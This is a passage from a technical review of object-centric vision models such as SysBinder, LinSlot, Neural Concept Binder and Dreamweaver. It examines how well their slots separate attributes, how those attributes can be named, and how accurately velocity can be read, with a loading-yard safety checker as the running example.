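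The comparison of DCI scores is somewhat uneven, because the scores treat single coordinates as the parts in the older models and blocks of at least 128 coordinates as the parts in SysBinder. A block can hold an attribute in rotated or twisted form without lowering its score. Position has a horizontal and a vertical component. If a slot of 64 coordinates stores each in its own coordinate and the probe relies on both equally, completeness for position is 0.83, whereas a block that holds both can score 1. Some of SysBinder's lead may come from this difference. The experiment without prototypes isn't affected, because it compares blocks with blocks.

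The probes are also classifiers, so they can predict a continuous attribute such as position only after someone divides it into ranges. High accuracy then means that the probe finds the right range, but it gives little information about the error in metres, which the rule for the loading yard would require.

To see what a block had learned, Singh and colleagues collected its values from many images and grouped similar ones into 12 clusters. On CLEVR-Easy, one block grouped objects by shape, another by colour and a third by position. On CLEVR-Tex, one block grouped spheres with very different surface textures. This is better evidence that the block isolates shape than a cluster of similar-looking objects would be, because the spheres differ in most other aspects of their appearance.

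Singh and colleagues also used these clusters to swap attributes. They inspected the clusters by hand to decide which blocks held colour, exchanged those blocks between two objects and decoded the result. In the example pictures from all three datasets, the objects exchange the chosen attribute and keep the others. The researchers also assembled new objects from the blocks of several images, and the decoder drew combinations that the model hadn't seen.

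Swapping tests whether a block controls an attribute in the decoded image, which DCI scores don't measure. But the swapped images, like the edits with delta directions, are reported without a success rate. Singh and colleagues write that "the absolute performance is still far from perfect".

### How much the rest of the design matters

Singh and colleagues also varied the number of blocks on CLEVR-Easy. With four blocks, both disentanglement and completeness were low, even though objects in this dataset have only three attributes. Eight blocks worked much better, and 16 brought little further gain. SysBinder apparently needs more than one spare block to train well.

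More prototypes per block also helped, especially with completeness. This suggests that lack of space alone doesn't explain why blocks become disentangled, since a larger memory should then have made them more entangled. Singh and colleagues suggest that a block with more prototypes can represent more of an attribute, so the model needs fewer blocks for it. A small memory can therefore prevent two attributes from sharing a block, but it can also force one attribute to spread over several.

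The decoder matters too. When Singh and colleagues replaced the transformer with the decoder from Slot Attention, disentanglement and completeness dropped sharply. The Slot Attention decoder receives each slot as one long vector, while the transformer receives the blocks separately, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the drop. When they kept the transformer and joined the blocks into one vector, the DCI scores fell only slightly, though the masks became much worse. The transformer seems to matter for some other reason, which the experiments don't identify.

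When the decoder received all the blocks without the coupler, it couldn't identify which ones belonged to the same object. Performance dropped severely, and some training runs failed completely. Removing the recurrent updates made the masks and DCI scores much worse, but sharing one set of update weights across blocks made little difference. When the blocks also shared a memory of prototypes, completeness fell, though not drastically. Singh and colleagues conclude that blocks need independent updates and independent access to the prototypes, but not necessarily separate weights.

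### LinSlot takes a finished slot apart

SysBinder has to discover objects and attributes in the same loop. Gandhi and colleagues separate these tasks in LinSlot, which first learns ordinary slots and then divides each one into blocks. The method relies on their assumption that a slot is a sum of contributions from different attributes, and their delta directions partly support this assumption.

LinSlot's model of the data starts with the attributes. For attribute $j$ of an object, such as colour, it first picks one of $K_j$ concepts, such as red, and then draws a particular value near the typical red. The block $c_j$ therefore follows a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for each concept:

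$$p(c_j) = w_1\, \mathcal N(c_j;\, m_1, V_1) + \dots + w_{K_j}\, \mathcal N(c_j;\, m_{K_j}, V_{K_j}).$$

Here $w_k$ is the probability of concept $k$, $m_k$ is its typical value and $V_k$ describes the variation around it. Each attribute has its own set of these. A function $f_j$ turns each block into a contribution to the slot, and the slot is the sum of these contributions plus an offset $b$ and some noise $\epsilon$:

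$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(c_j) + b + \epsilon.$$

The image then depends on all the slots together.

LinSlot recovers the blocks from a slot using block attention. It learns 192 vectors $u_k$ and projects the slot onto each of them, which gives $v_k = (s \cdot u_k)\,u_k$. The blocks start from random values and compete for these projections, much as slots compete for patches of the image. Each block then goes through its own recurrent update and prototype memory, as in SysBinder, and the process repeats three times.

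Projections can help, as in the earlier example of a rotated slot, where one direction gives position and another gives size. Two blocks can separate the attributes if each attends to the projection onto one of these directions. No fixed pair of directions separates them in the twisted slot.

Training has two phases. In the first, LinSlot trains an improved version of SLATE, called SLATE+, to reconstruct images without any blocks. In the second, it freezes the decoder, adds the blocks and minimises

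$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{image}} + \lambda \sum_i \Big\lVert s_i - \Big(\sum_j f_j(c_{j,i}) + b\Big)\Big\rVert.$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises blocks that don't add up to the original slot. In each batch, the decoder decodes half of the slots directly from Slot Attention and the other half after they have been rebuilt from their blocks. The blocks therefore have to preserve what the decoder needs from the slot.

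The full derivation also includes a penalty for blocks that deviate from their Gaussian mixtures. Gandhi and colleagues leave it out, arguing that mixing prototypes makes it zero. But they prove in the appendix only that a weighted mix of prototypes minimises an upper bound on the penalty, if all the Gaussians have the same simple shape and one term is ignored. That helps to justify the prototype step, but it doesn't make the penalty zero.

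### What the theorem covers

Gandhi and colleagues also prove that the slots determine the blocks, provided that the model of the data is correct and the slots are given. The functions $f_j$ must be piecewise affine, and the blocks together must not have more coordinates than the slot, so $M d_{\text{block}} \le d_{\text{slot}}$. The number of concepts for one attribute must not equal the product of the numbers for two others. Under these conditions, two models with the same distribution of slots have the same blocks up to their order, a shift, and the scale of each coordinate, so a block for position might not be in metres.

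The proof treats all the blocks of an object as one long vector. With eight colours and three shapes, this vector forms 24 clusters, one for each combination. An existing theorem about Gaussian mixtures fixes the vector's coordinates up to order, scale and shift. The next step is to show that coordinates can't move from one block to another. Gandhi and colleagues argue that a block that mixed colour and shape coordinates would have 24 clusters, which a model that allows only eight or three clusters in each block couldn't represent.

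This last step seems to need a further assumption. Suppose two attributes each have four equally likely concepts, and each block arranges its concepts as a two-by-two grid, so that each coordinate alone has only two clusters. If the two blocks exchange one coordinate, each block still has four clusters and two independent coordinates. When the contributions to the slot are linear, the correct arrangement can't be determined from the slots. Position could cause this problem in practice, since horizontal and vertical position often vary independently. The theorem would therefore have to exclude attributes that consist of independent parts.

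The trained models also don't meet the condition on size. Each slot has 192 numbers, but so does each block, so eight blocks have 1,536 numbers and sixteen have 3,072. The theorem also takes the slots as given, so it doesn't guarantee that each slot describes one object or that two training runs produce the same slots. Gandhi and colleagues list a proof for the whole process as future work.

### LinSlot against SysBinder

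On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, LinSlot had higher disentanglement and completeness than SysBinder, Slot Attention and SLATE+, and also found objects more accurately. On CLEVR-Tex, it matched the best model on disentanglement and completeness. Its informativeness was below the best on CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex. A variant, LinSlotB, which passes the blocks directly to the decoder and trains everything together, closed this gap. This suggests that the lower informativeness came from how LinSlot connects the blocks to the decoder, not from block attention itself.

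Part of LinSlot's advantage in finding objects may come from SLATE+, whose masks already scored 94% on CLEVR-Easy, against 82% for the original SLATE. In the swapping test, both models did well on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Tex, but SysBinder had trouble with size on CLEVR-Hard. Gandhi and colleagues used the best training run of each model for these pictures.

They also tested which parts of the training procedure matter, though they don't name the dataset:

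| Training | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Without a separate first phase | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Also without decoding rebuilt slots | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Training collapsed in one of the four possible combinations, but the paper's text and table differ on which one. In the table, the model with the most mixed blocks also has the best masks, so how well a model finds objects is again a poor guide to how well it separates attributes within its slots. Unlike SysBinder, LinSlot worked equally well without the recurrent unit and the small network that update each block.

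### One attribute in several blocks

LinSlot's disentanglement of 0.97 means that a typical block encodes almost only one attribute, but its completeness of 0.73 means that an attribute often occupies more than one block. If an attribute is spread evenly over $n$ of $M$ blocks, its completeness is $1 - \log_M n$. A score of 0.73 corresponds to about 1.7 blocks per attribute when there are eight blocks, and about 2.1 when there are sixteen.

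The model has eight blocks for the three attributes in CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Tex, and sixteen for the five in CLEVR-Hard. Unless many blocks stay empty, some attributes must occupy several, so this kind of spreading is likely. The experiment with four blocks suggests that one can't simply remove the spare blocks, at least in SysBinder.

Stammer and colleagues found, for example, that one of SysBinder's 16 blocks mixed colour with size. They trained a classifier on images of single objects and checked which blocks it relied on. When it recognised a large grey cube, four of these blocks represented "grey". When it recognised a small metal cube, four represented "small", and one block was in both groups. They also found blocks that held position and others that seemed to hold nothing useful.

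How the blocks share an attribute affects how a checker can audit it. If one block holds horizontal position and another holds vertical position, the checker can read both. If both blocks hold the full position, the checker can compare the two copies, although the model may use only one for its predictions. If each block holds an unclear fraction of the position, the checker again needs a probe that combines them. The completeness score is the same in all three cases as long as the overall probe gives both blocks equal importance. Training a separate probe on each block would help tell these cases apart.

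Swapping has the same problem. If colour occupies two blocks and someone exchanges only one, the decoder receives contradictory information about the object. A swap may therefore fail because the person chose too few blocks, even if no block mixes attributes.

### Random starts and real scenes

An attribute can end up in a different block each time the model is trained. In Singh and colleagues' SysBinder model for CLEVR-Easy, block 3 holds shape and block 2 holds colour. In the one that Stammer and colleagues trained on the same dataset, block 2 holds shape and block 8 holds colour. A checker written for one training run would therefore read the wrong attributes in another.

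How well the blocks separate attributes also varies between runs. Gandhi and colleagues report less variation for LinSlot than for SysBinder and take this as a sign that their theorem works in practice. They may be right, but the trained models don't meet the theorem's condition on size, and the two-phase training could also have made the results more stable. Choosing the best run, as they did for the swapping test, is harder without the labelled objects that DCI scores require.

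All the disentanglement results for SysBinder and LinSlot come from computer-generated scenes. The CLEVR variants show a few large, simple solids, and every object has the same short list of attributes. Gandhi and colleagues also used the more realistic MOVi-C, but only to test whether slots are additive, and the evidence was much weaker than on CLEVR. Singh and colleagues leave natural scenes to future work.

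A real yard would also break some of the assumptions behind the blocks. LinSlot's model draws each attribute independently, from a distribution that all objects share. But vehicles are larger than people and mostly stay on the roadway, so class, size and position depend on each other. It could be simpler for a model to put class and size in one block, and the training loss would not discourage this. Some attributes also apply only to certain objects, so the same block could hold posture for people and fork height for forklifts. A checker would then have to know an object's class before it could interpret that block.

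Lighting is also difficult because it changes the appearance of every object at once. LinSlot has no block for lighting and treats it as noise, but the change from noon to dusk is systematic and could shift many blocks in the same direction. Both models work on still images, so neither can learn a block for velocity, which another model, Dreamweaver, is designed to capture from video.

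## Giving the parts of a slot their names

Even if each block of a slot holds exactly one attribute, someone has to find out which block holds colour, and do so again after retraining. More unlabelled images don't help because, by the impossibility theorem, they don't even determine what the parts are.

The names for the parts of a slot have to come from outside the images. An engineer can train the model on labelled attributes, show it pairs of images that differ in one known attribute, or ask a person to inspect the slot's code after training.

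### Labels for every object

Locatello and colleagues used labels in a second set of experiments with Slot Attention in 2020. They replaced the decoder with a small network, shared by all slots, that predicts an object's position, shape, material, colour and size from each slot. The network also outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the slot contains an object.

The labels of an image form a list of objects in no particular order, which the researchers pad with empty entries until it is as long as the number of slots, $K$. Write $\hat y_j$ for the output from slot $j$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th entry in the list. The loss is

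$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell\big(\hat y_{\pi(i)},\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction and $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing slots with entries. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing, as it does when researchers match slots to objects for a probe.

The test counted a prediction as correct only if shape, material, colour and size were all right and the position was within a chosen distance of the true one. A model that got each of the first four attributes right 97% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 89% of the time. The combined score (average precision) doesn't show which attribute failed, which matters for the yard rule because it uses position but not colour.

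Slot Attention matched or beat the leading earlier method, which had a deeper image encoder. Its precision fell gradually as the permitted distance shrank, and when a model trained on at most six objects was tested on up to ten. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) reports three variants that did much better on the same task. They treat the division of patches among slots as a transport problem and solve it by repeated rescaling. The paper suggests that this settles the competition between slots more completely.

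Dedhia and Jha (2024), in *Neural Slot Interpreters*, use labels in a more flexible format. They write scene annotations in a simple XML-like language, organised by object, and train a model to link these descriptions to slots. The resulting slots were better than unsupervised ones at finding objects in real-world images. Their main test is retrieval, which means finding the scene that fits a description or the description that fits a scene. Success at retrieval shows that slots and descriptions correspond, but it doesn't show which part of a slot encodes the colour.

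Names defined by labels stay valid after retraining. The labels determine which output is position in every run, so a new run only requires a new test of that output's accuracy. But the name applies to the added network's output. The slot itself can be as mixed as before, and a world model may still rely on another copy of the position in it.

Labels also take more work to produce outside a simulator. The program that drew CLEVR's 70,000 training images supplied their labels too. In a real yard, someone would have to record the class and measured position of each person and vehicle in many frames.

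### Why a flat code fails when objects have no order

Recording a change takes less work. If two images are identical except that one vehicle has moved, it is enough to record that its position changed and nothing else did, without knowing where the vehicle was.

In 2022, Ahuja and colleagues developed a method of this kind for models with a single latent vector. For a pair of images $x$ and $x'$, let $\delta$ be a vector with one nonzero entry, which stands for the attribute that changed. Training looks for an encoder $f$ that minimises the average of

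$$\lVert f(x) + \delta - f(x') \rVert^2 .$$

If the pairs include a change in every attribute, and some technical conditions hold, the best encoder recovers each attribute in its own coordinate. Only the coordinates' order, scales and constant offsets remain unknown. The proof requires that different latent vectors always produce different images.

Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, show that this requirement fails when an image contains several objects. Swapping two identical balls in the latent vector gives a different vector that produces the same image.

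An encoder could avoid this by always listing the objects in a fixed order, such as left to right, but then a small movement can change the code in a misleading way. Suppose the balls are at different heights, with horizontal positions 0.45 and 0.50, so the code is $(0.45, 0.50)$. If the left ball moves right by 0.1, it passes the other one and the code becomes $(0.50, 0.55)$, as if both balls had moved by 0.05.

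No other sorting rule removes the problem. If four identical balls sit at the corners of a square and the arrangement turns by 90 degrees, the last image is the same as the first, so it must have the same code. But each ball is now where its neighbour was, so at some point during the turn, coordinates must have jumped from one ball to another. Such jumps are hard for a network to learn and spoil the comparison between the two images of a pair.

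Mansouri and colleagues measured the effect with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each output with an attribute and averages the correlations. A perfect score is 1. On flat shapes that varied only in position, an ordinary network with one output vector scored 0.40 with two shapes, 0.25 with three and 0.21 with four. When every shape had its own colour, which gives the shapes a natural order, the same kind of network scored 0.96 to 0.99.

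### Learning from changes with slots

Slots don't need an order. Mansouri and colleagues start from SA-MESH, one of the variants that use optimal transport, and add a small network for each attribute. Each of these networks turns the 64 numbers of a slot into a single number, and all slots share them. Write $p(s)$ for the list of these numbers for slot $s$, and $\hat x$ for the reconstructed image. Training minimises the average of

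$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \min_{i,j}\, \big\lVert p(s'_j) - (p(s_i) + \delta) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $s_i$ is a slot from the first image of a pair and $s'_j$ is a slot from the second.

The second term searches for the object that changed. In the example with the two balls, 0.45 plus 0.1 equals 0.55, so the search pairs the right ball with itself. To reduce errors, the model can start the slots of the second image from those of the first, which usually keeps each object in its slot.

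Because all slots share the small networks, a change to one object also teaches the model how to read the others. With four objects and five attributes each, the theorem for a flat vector requires 20 different changes, while the version for slots requires five. The practical gain was larger. With four two-dimensional objects, the slot model needed only 100 training samples for nearly perfect scores, while a network using a flat vector needed about 100 times as many, even when the objects had a natural order.

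The following MCC scores are for scenes with two, three and four objects. For comparison, the last two columns show scores for slots that were trained only to reconstruct images, then reduced to a few numbers without using information about changes. Principal components are the directions along which the slots vary most.

| Images | Attributes | Trained on changes | Principal components | Random projection |
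|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Position | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Flat | Position, colour | 0.95–1.00 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Flat | Position, colour, size, rotation | 0.93–0.95 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.50–0.58 |
| 3D | Position, colour | 0.99 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.54–0.62 |
| 3D | Position, colour, size, rotation | 0.89–0.92 | 0.64–0.78 | 0.46–0.50 |

The advantage is clearest in the 3D scenes. On flat images, principal components already recover position perfectly. Mansouri and colleagues attribute this to the position embedding in Slot Attention.

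A linear probe trained with labels on the ordinary slots scored 1.0 in every setting. So the slots of these simple scenes already contained each attribute along a linear direction, and the pairs of images helped find those directions without labels. Fitting the probe would be better for someone who has the labels.

An MCC of 0.9 also leaves room for large errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the typical error is 44% of the attribute's standard deviation, even after the best correction for scale and offset. If a vehicle's position has a standard deviation of 4 m, that is about 1.7 m, compared with about 0.6 m at a correlation of 0.99. Because the MCC is an average over all the attributes, the error in position may be larger or smaller than this.

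The tests were easy in some respects. The backgrounds were plain, and any attribute that a model wasn't meant to learn had the same value throughout the dataset, so the position output never had to ignore an attribute that the pairs didn't cover.

### From changes to metres

In these tests the model didn't receive the size of each change. Training used a stand-in value of 0.1 for all of them, so the outputs had arbitrary units. To name the outputs, someone can change one known attribute at a time and see which output changes. This takes one test per attribute.

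If the engineer knows the size of each change, the method can also give physical units. Suppose a driver moves a vehicle by measured distances, and $\delta$ contains those distances in metres. An encoder that satisfies $f(x) + \delta = f(x')$ for every pair must then give position in metres, up to an unknown zero point. If two objects share that zero point, the distance between them doesn't depend on it, so in principle this is enough for the yard rule. Mansouri and colleagues concentrate on changes of unknown size, so their tables don't include this case.

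Their 3D results are also encouraging because the outputs closely tracked the objects' coordinates on the floor, even though the camera views the floor at an angle. In contrast, the reserved position numbers in Invariant Slot Attention and iSEE are image coordinates, which someone still has to convert to floor coordinates.

Class is harder to learn this way, because no recording shows a person turning into a vehicle. In the experiments, cubes could turn into cones because a computer drew the images. Without pairs in which the class changes, the zero point for position might differ between people and vehicles. An encoder that adds 1 m to the position of every person and nothing to that of a vehicle still satisfies the equation for every pair in which something moves. Distances between people would be correct, but a distance between a person and a vehicle could be wrong by up to 1 m. A few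 measurements of a person and a vehicle at known points would reveal this offset.

Real changes also rarely happen one at a time. A vehicle turning a corner changes position and orientation together, and the daylight may change between the two frames. Mansouri and colleagues describe a way to match slots when several attributes of several objects change at once, but it requires every object to change by a clearly different amount.

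### Naming a finished code

*Neural Concept Binder* needs neither labels nor pairs during training. It clusters the codes in each block that SysBinder has learned, using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without being given their number in advance. For each cluster, it stores the average code and several representative examples. To describe a new object, it compares each of the object's blocks with the stored codes for that block and returns the number of the cluster with the closest one. A slot of 2,048 numbers becomes a list of at most 16 cluster numbers, which Stammer, Wüst and colleagues call concepts.

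A person can then ask what cluster 3 in block 2 means. The system can show example objects from the cluster, compare them with objects from another cluster, or list the clusters with the most similar codes. It can also swap a stored code into another object's slot, as in SysBinder's tests, to show which attribute changes. The person can merge two clusters that mean the same thing, delete a useless cluster, or add a new one from examples, without retraining the network.

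Inspecting all the clusters takes a while. On CLEVR-Easy there were eight blocks, most with at most 20 clusters, so there could be up to 160 clusters to inspect. On CLEVR there were 16 blocks, most with at most 50 clusters, so there could be up to 800.

Much of this naming can be done with only a few labels. Stammer and colleagues trained decision trees to predict attributes from the cluster numbers. With only 20 labelled examples, the trees were 94.2% accurate on CLEVR-Easy and 88.6% on CLEVR, compared with 64.9% and 79.1% for trees that used SysBinder's original numbers. The 94.2% is close to the best possible. If the 20 examples are a random sample, they will miss any given one of the eight colours 7% of the time, so even perfect clusters would average only about 96.5% over shape and colour. With 2,000 examples, the trees that used SysBinder's original numbers were slightly more accurate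 on both datasets.

Stammer and colleagues also built Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. All objects that stand for 1 might be yellow spheres. The solver first learns which objects stand for each digit from a few example pictures, then reads 51 filled cells. One misread cell can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with ten example pictures per digit, and the standard deviation over three training runs.

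| Source of the attributes | CLEVR-Easy | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| True attributes | 100 | 100 |
| Slot Attention trained on labels | 44.4 ± 2.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |
| Neural Concept Binder | 63.2 ± 27.5 | 38.2 ± 27.0 |
| The same, corrected by GPT-4 | 61.8 ± 26.1 | 27.8 ± 20.1 |
| The same, corrected by a simulated person | 70.1 ± 21.5 | 49.0 ± 37.1 |

Without corrections, Neural Concept Binder had an average error of only 1.35% per cell on CLEVR-Easy. If errors were independent, that rate would spoil half of the puzzles. Small error rates also add up in a safety checker, which reads many objects many times a day.

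The large standard deviations mean that some training runs produced good concepts and others poor ones. Labels gave much steadier results. They also did better than the clusters on CLEVR, where objects have more attributes, but worse on CLEVR-Easy.

The "person" making the corrections was a decision tree that learned from the true attributes which clusters were unimportant and then deleted them. No real people took part, so this result only shows how much accurate feedback could help. GPT-4's corrections helped when there was one example picture per digit. With ten, they did harm because GPT-4 described the pictures inconsistently and removed useful clusters. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model might do better.

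### How a name can be wrong

Some clusters mix two concepts. Of the clusters that Stammer and colleagues inspected, one contained red and grey objects, and another contained small objects and blue ones. A person who looks at too few examples can miss this. If one tenth of a cluster called "vehicle" consists of people, ten random examples will all show vehicles 35% of the time. It takes 29 random examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one person, and 299 if people make up one hundredth of the cluster. The stored examples may be even less reliable, because the method chooses them to be representative and is likely to leave out the odd cases.

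Clusters represent position poorly because position is continuous. A block would need 1,600 clusters to divide a 20 m by 20 m yard into squares 0.5 m wide. Stammer and colleagues added the concepts "left" and "right" by merging or replacing clusters in a position block, in a single training run, but the yard rule needs much finer distinctions.

A name can fit every example and still be wrong if two attributes always occur together, just as a probe for class may actually detect position. If everyone in the yard wears an orange jacket, a cluster called "person" might really stand for orange jackets, and a visitor in a grey coat would fall outside it. Looking at more examples from the same yard wouldn't reveal the mistake. Stammer and colleagues measured the effect of such a pairing on an image classifier that used their concepts. In the training images for one class, all large cubes were grey.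 The classifier was 99.2% accurate on new images with the same pattern, but 79.3% accurate when large cubes could have any colour. Setting the "grey" concepts to zero and retraining the classifier removed much of the problem, but someone had to know that grey was misleading and which concepts stood for it.

Swapping codes is a better test for this kind of error than looking at examples. If putting the "person" code into another slot produces only an orange patch, the name is wrong. But the decoder has learned from the same images, so it may draw a person in an orange jacket whether the code represents the person or just the color.

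Names can also lose their meaning outside the training data. The dictionary returns the closest cluster even when none is close, so a type of vehicle the model has never seen still gets an existing name. In a variant of the method, the several closest codes vote, which gives a rough measure of confidence. But if they all belong to one cluster, the vote is unanimous however far away the new object is. A checker would have to look at the distance itself and raise an alarm when it is too large.

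Training on changes has a related weakness when an attribute's values wrap around. Hue is measured around a colour wheel, so hues of 0 and 1 are the same red. Mansouri and colleagues point out that their model would treat the step from one to the other as a large change, and they chose the colours in their tests to avoid this. They also limited rotation to 45 degrees, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. A vehicle's heading has the same problem, since 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction. An output called "heading" could work well for most directions and fail for vehicles that face one particular way.

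## Velocity and other properties that a single image does not show

A photograph of the loading yard shows a van's colour and position but not its speed. A parked van and a van passing through the same spot at 3 m/s can produce the same image, and Slot Attention then gives them the same slot, apart from differences due to its random initialization. A checker that reads only the slot must therefore give both vans the same verdict, by the proposition of Mootz and colleagues.

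A single image can still contain clues about motion, such as blur or a person's stride. Position can cause errors in a probe for speed, as it can in a probe for class. If vans in the loading bay are nearly always parked, the probe may predict a speed near zero for a van that starts to roll there.

### Where a video model can keep velocity

A video model can store velocity in the slot itself if each frame's slots start from those of the previous frame, because a slot can then accumulate information over time. In other models, each slot describes only its own frame, and velocity exists only as the difference between successive slots of the same object. The network that predicts the next slots may also have its own memory. This can be a hidden state, which could hold the velocity, or a list of earlier slots, from which the network recomputes the motion at every step.

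An auditor has to know which of these applies, because a probe on the current slot can recover velocity only if the slot holds it. This also matters during planning, when the checker evaluates predicted states without new camera frames. The checker can always compare two predicted positions, but this gives the average velocity over the last step. If the van hit something during that step, the predictor's memory may already hold a different velocity for the next one. After a restart the memory is empty, so the checker should treat every velocity as unknown.

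A simple test uses two clips that end in the same image, one of a parked van and one of a moving van. If the final slots are the same, they don't contain the velocity. If they differ, the auditor can swap them between the clips and check whether the predicted motion depends on the slot or on the memory.

### How position errors become velocity errors

The usual estimate of velocity from two position readings $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$, taken $\Delta t$ apart, is the finite difference

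$$\hat v_t = \frac{\hat p_t - \hat p_{t-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

If the position readings have errors $e_{t-1}$ and $e_t$, the velocity has an error of $(e_t - e_{t-1})/\Delta t$. A constant error cancels, but errors in opposite directions add up. At 10 frames a second, position errors of up to 2 cm can make the velocity wrong by up to $0.04/0.1 = 0.4$ m/s. To catch every vehicle moving faster than 1 m/s, the checker has to raise the alarm at a measured velocity of 0.6 m/s, so it will sometimes raise it for a van moving at 0.2 m/s. If the position errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the velocity error has a standard deviation of 0.28 m/s.

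A position error of two centimetres is already optimistic. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports typical errors of 22 to 30 mm for an object's position in one robot task, where distances are on the scale of a robot arm. With the 0.25 m error assumed for the yard in the first section, the velocity could be wrong by 5 m/s.

Comparing frames that are further apart reduces this error but delays the reading. Suppose position errors are at most $\epsilon$ and a vehicle accelerates at up to $a$. Over an interval $T$, the estimate can differ from the current velocity by at most

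$$\frac{2\epsilon}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}.$$

The bound on the velocity error is smallest, at $2\sqrt{\epsilon a}$, when the interval between position measurements is $T = 2\sqrt{\epsilon/a}$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest position error and $a$ is the largest acceleration. For a van that accelerates at up to 0.5 m/s², position errors of up to 2 cm give a best interval of 0.4 s and a bound of 0.2 m/s. With position errors of up to 0.25 m, the best interval is 1.4 s and the bound is 0.7 m/s, which makes the velocity estimate a poor basis for applying a limit of 1 m/s.

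Some errors are systematic. When a van drives behind a container, the front edge of its visible part stays at the container's edge while the rear keeps moving. The centre of the visible part then moves at half the van's speed, so a van moving at 1.6 m/s appears to move at 0.8 m/s. Slot matching can also fail. If two people stand 0.5 m apart and their slots are swapped between frames, each appears to move at 5 m/s.

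### Velocity coordinates in STOVE

A model of how objects move can correct some of these errors. *Structured Object-Aware Physics Prediction for Video Modeling and Planning* (Kossen, Stelzner and colleagues, 2019) introduced STOVE, which gives every object a vector. The first six numbers are the horizontal and vertical components of the object's position, size and velocity. The other numbers help with prediction and have no fixed meaning.

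STOVE estimates velocity twice. It takes the difference between an object's positions in two successive frames, after pairing the objects so that their total movement is as small as possible. A graph neural network, which computes how each pair of objects interacts, also predicts the velocity from the previous state. Each estimate is a Gaussian distribution, and STOVE multiplies the two. If the difference gives 1.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.28 and the network predicts 0.9 m/s with 0.14, the network's estimate gets four times the weight and the result is 0.96 m/s. Combining the estimates helps when the network's prediction is accurate, but if the network's standard deviation is too small, the result can smooth away a real burst of acceleration.

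Kossen and colleagues trained STOVE without labels on greyscale videos of billiard balls and of balls that attract each other. Given eight frames, it predicted the next 92. Over the first ten predictions on billiards, its average position error was about 4.2% of the image width, compared with 2.3% for a network that received the true positions and velocities. A version of STOVE without the velocity coordinates had an error of 4.6%. This small increase suggests that the unnamed numbers can represent much of the motion when the velocity coordinates are missing.

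These tests score pixels and positions. Their closest measure to velocity is the total kinetic energy of the predicted balls, which depends on their squared speeds. It correctly stayed constant for 100,000 steps, but every billiards training video had the same total energy, so the model could learn that one value. The speeds used to calculate the energy also come from differences between predicted positions, so the result doesn't check the six named numbers.

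### What changes and what stays the same

*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides each slot into static features, such as texture, and dynamic features, such as position. The data are a million recorded steps from each of seven simple video games. The model computes slots from a pretrained image encoder's features. Early in training, outlines from a separate segmentation model limit which patches each slot can use, and this limit is gradually removed. In one game, the slots' masks scored 0.80 on the adjusted Rand index for foreground objects, compared with 0.54 for a version trained without the outlines.

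The loss for the static features makes them similar across time for the same slot and different between slots. The dynamic features must supply whatever else is needed to reconstruct the slot. A second network predicts whether a static and a dynamic part belong to the same slot, and training changes the dynamic part to make this harder to predict.

This division doesn't isolate velocity. Both parts are computed from a slot that is itself computed from one frame, so the dynamic part can describe what changes but not how fast it changes. The history of each object is in the hidden state of the network that predicts the next slots, so an auditor would have to look for velocity there. Wang and colleagues report more accurate predictions than DreamerV3's, but predictions can improve even if velocity can't be read from either part of the slot.

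If a slot did contain velocity, the same loss would also misplace it. An object moving at constant velocity has the same velocity in every frame, so the loss would count its velocity as static. In the yard, the position of a van that stays parked for a whole clip is also static, and storing it helps distinguish that van's slot from others.

### Learning motion by predicting several frames

*Dreamweaver* (Baek, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends SysBinder's blocks to video, so each block carries its content from one frame to the next. The decoder has to draw several future frames from the final slots alone. The model is trained on how good these drawings are, without labels.

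A model trained only to reconstruct the current frame gains little by storing velocity. Baek and colleagues blame this for the failure of earlier video slot models to learn concepts such as direction. Predicting a single future frame may not be enough either. If an object at position $p$ moves at a constant velocity $v$, its position in the next frame is $p + v\Delta t$. A slot could store only this sum, which does not determine $p$ or $v$. To draw the frame after that as well, the decoder needs $p + 2v\Delta t$, and the two future positions together determine both $p$ and $v$. But the slot could store those two positions instead of a velocity. Predicting several frames therefore makes velocity recoverable but does not put it in a separate block. That separation has to come from the prototypes and the independent updates.

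Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, found the same benefit from longer predictions in a model without slots. In their simulation, a robot finger pushes a single object, and a linear probe reads the object's velocity from the state of the prediction network. When the model predicted only the next step, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.30. Predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead raised it to 0.64. Three separate predictions of the next step, with the same total weight in the loss, reached only 0.39, so most of the gain came from predicting further ahead.

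Dreamweaver's five datasets contain flat shapes or simple 3D objects. In three of them, each object keeps moving in a single direction, such as up or left. In the other two, objects follow patterns, such as a clockwise square, or change colour in steps. Baek and colleagues report better DCI results for Dreamweaver than for SysBinder, STEVE (a slot model for video), and a world model with one vector per frame. The tests cover motion as well as colour and shape, so they come closer to measuring velocity than a comparison of pixels does. However, they involve telling apart directions such as left and up, which is much easier than telling 0.9 m/s from 1.1 m/s.

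### Positions from masks in MOSH-WM

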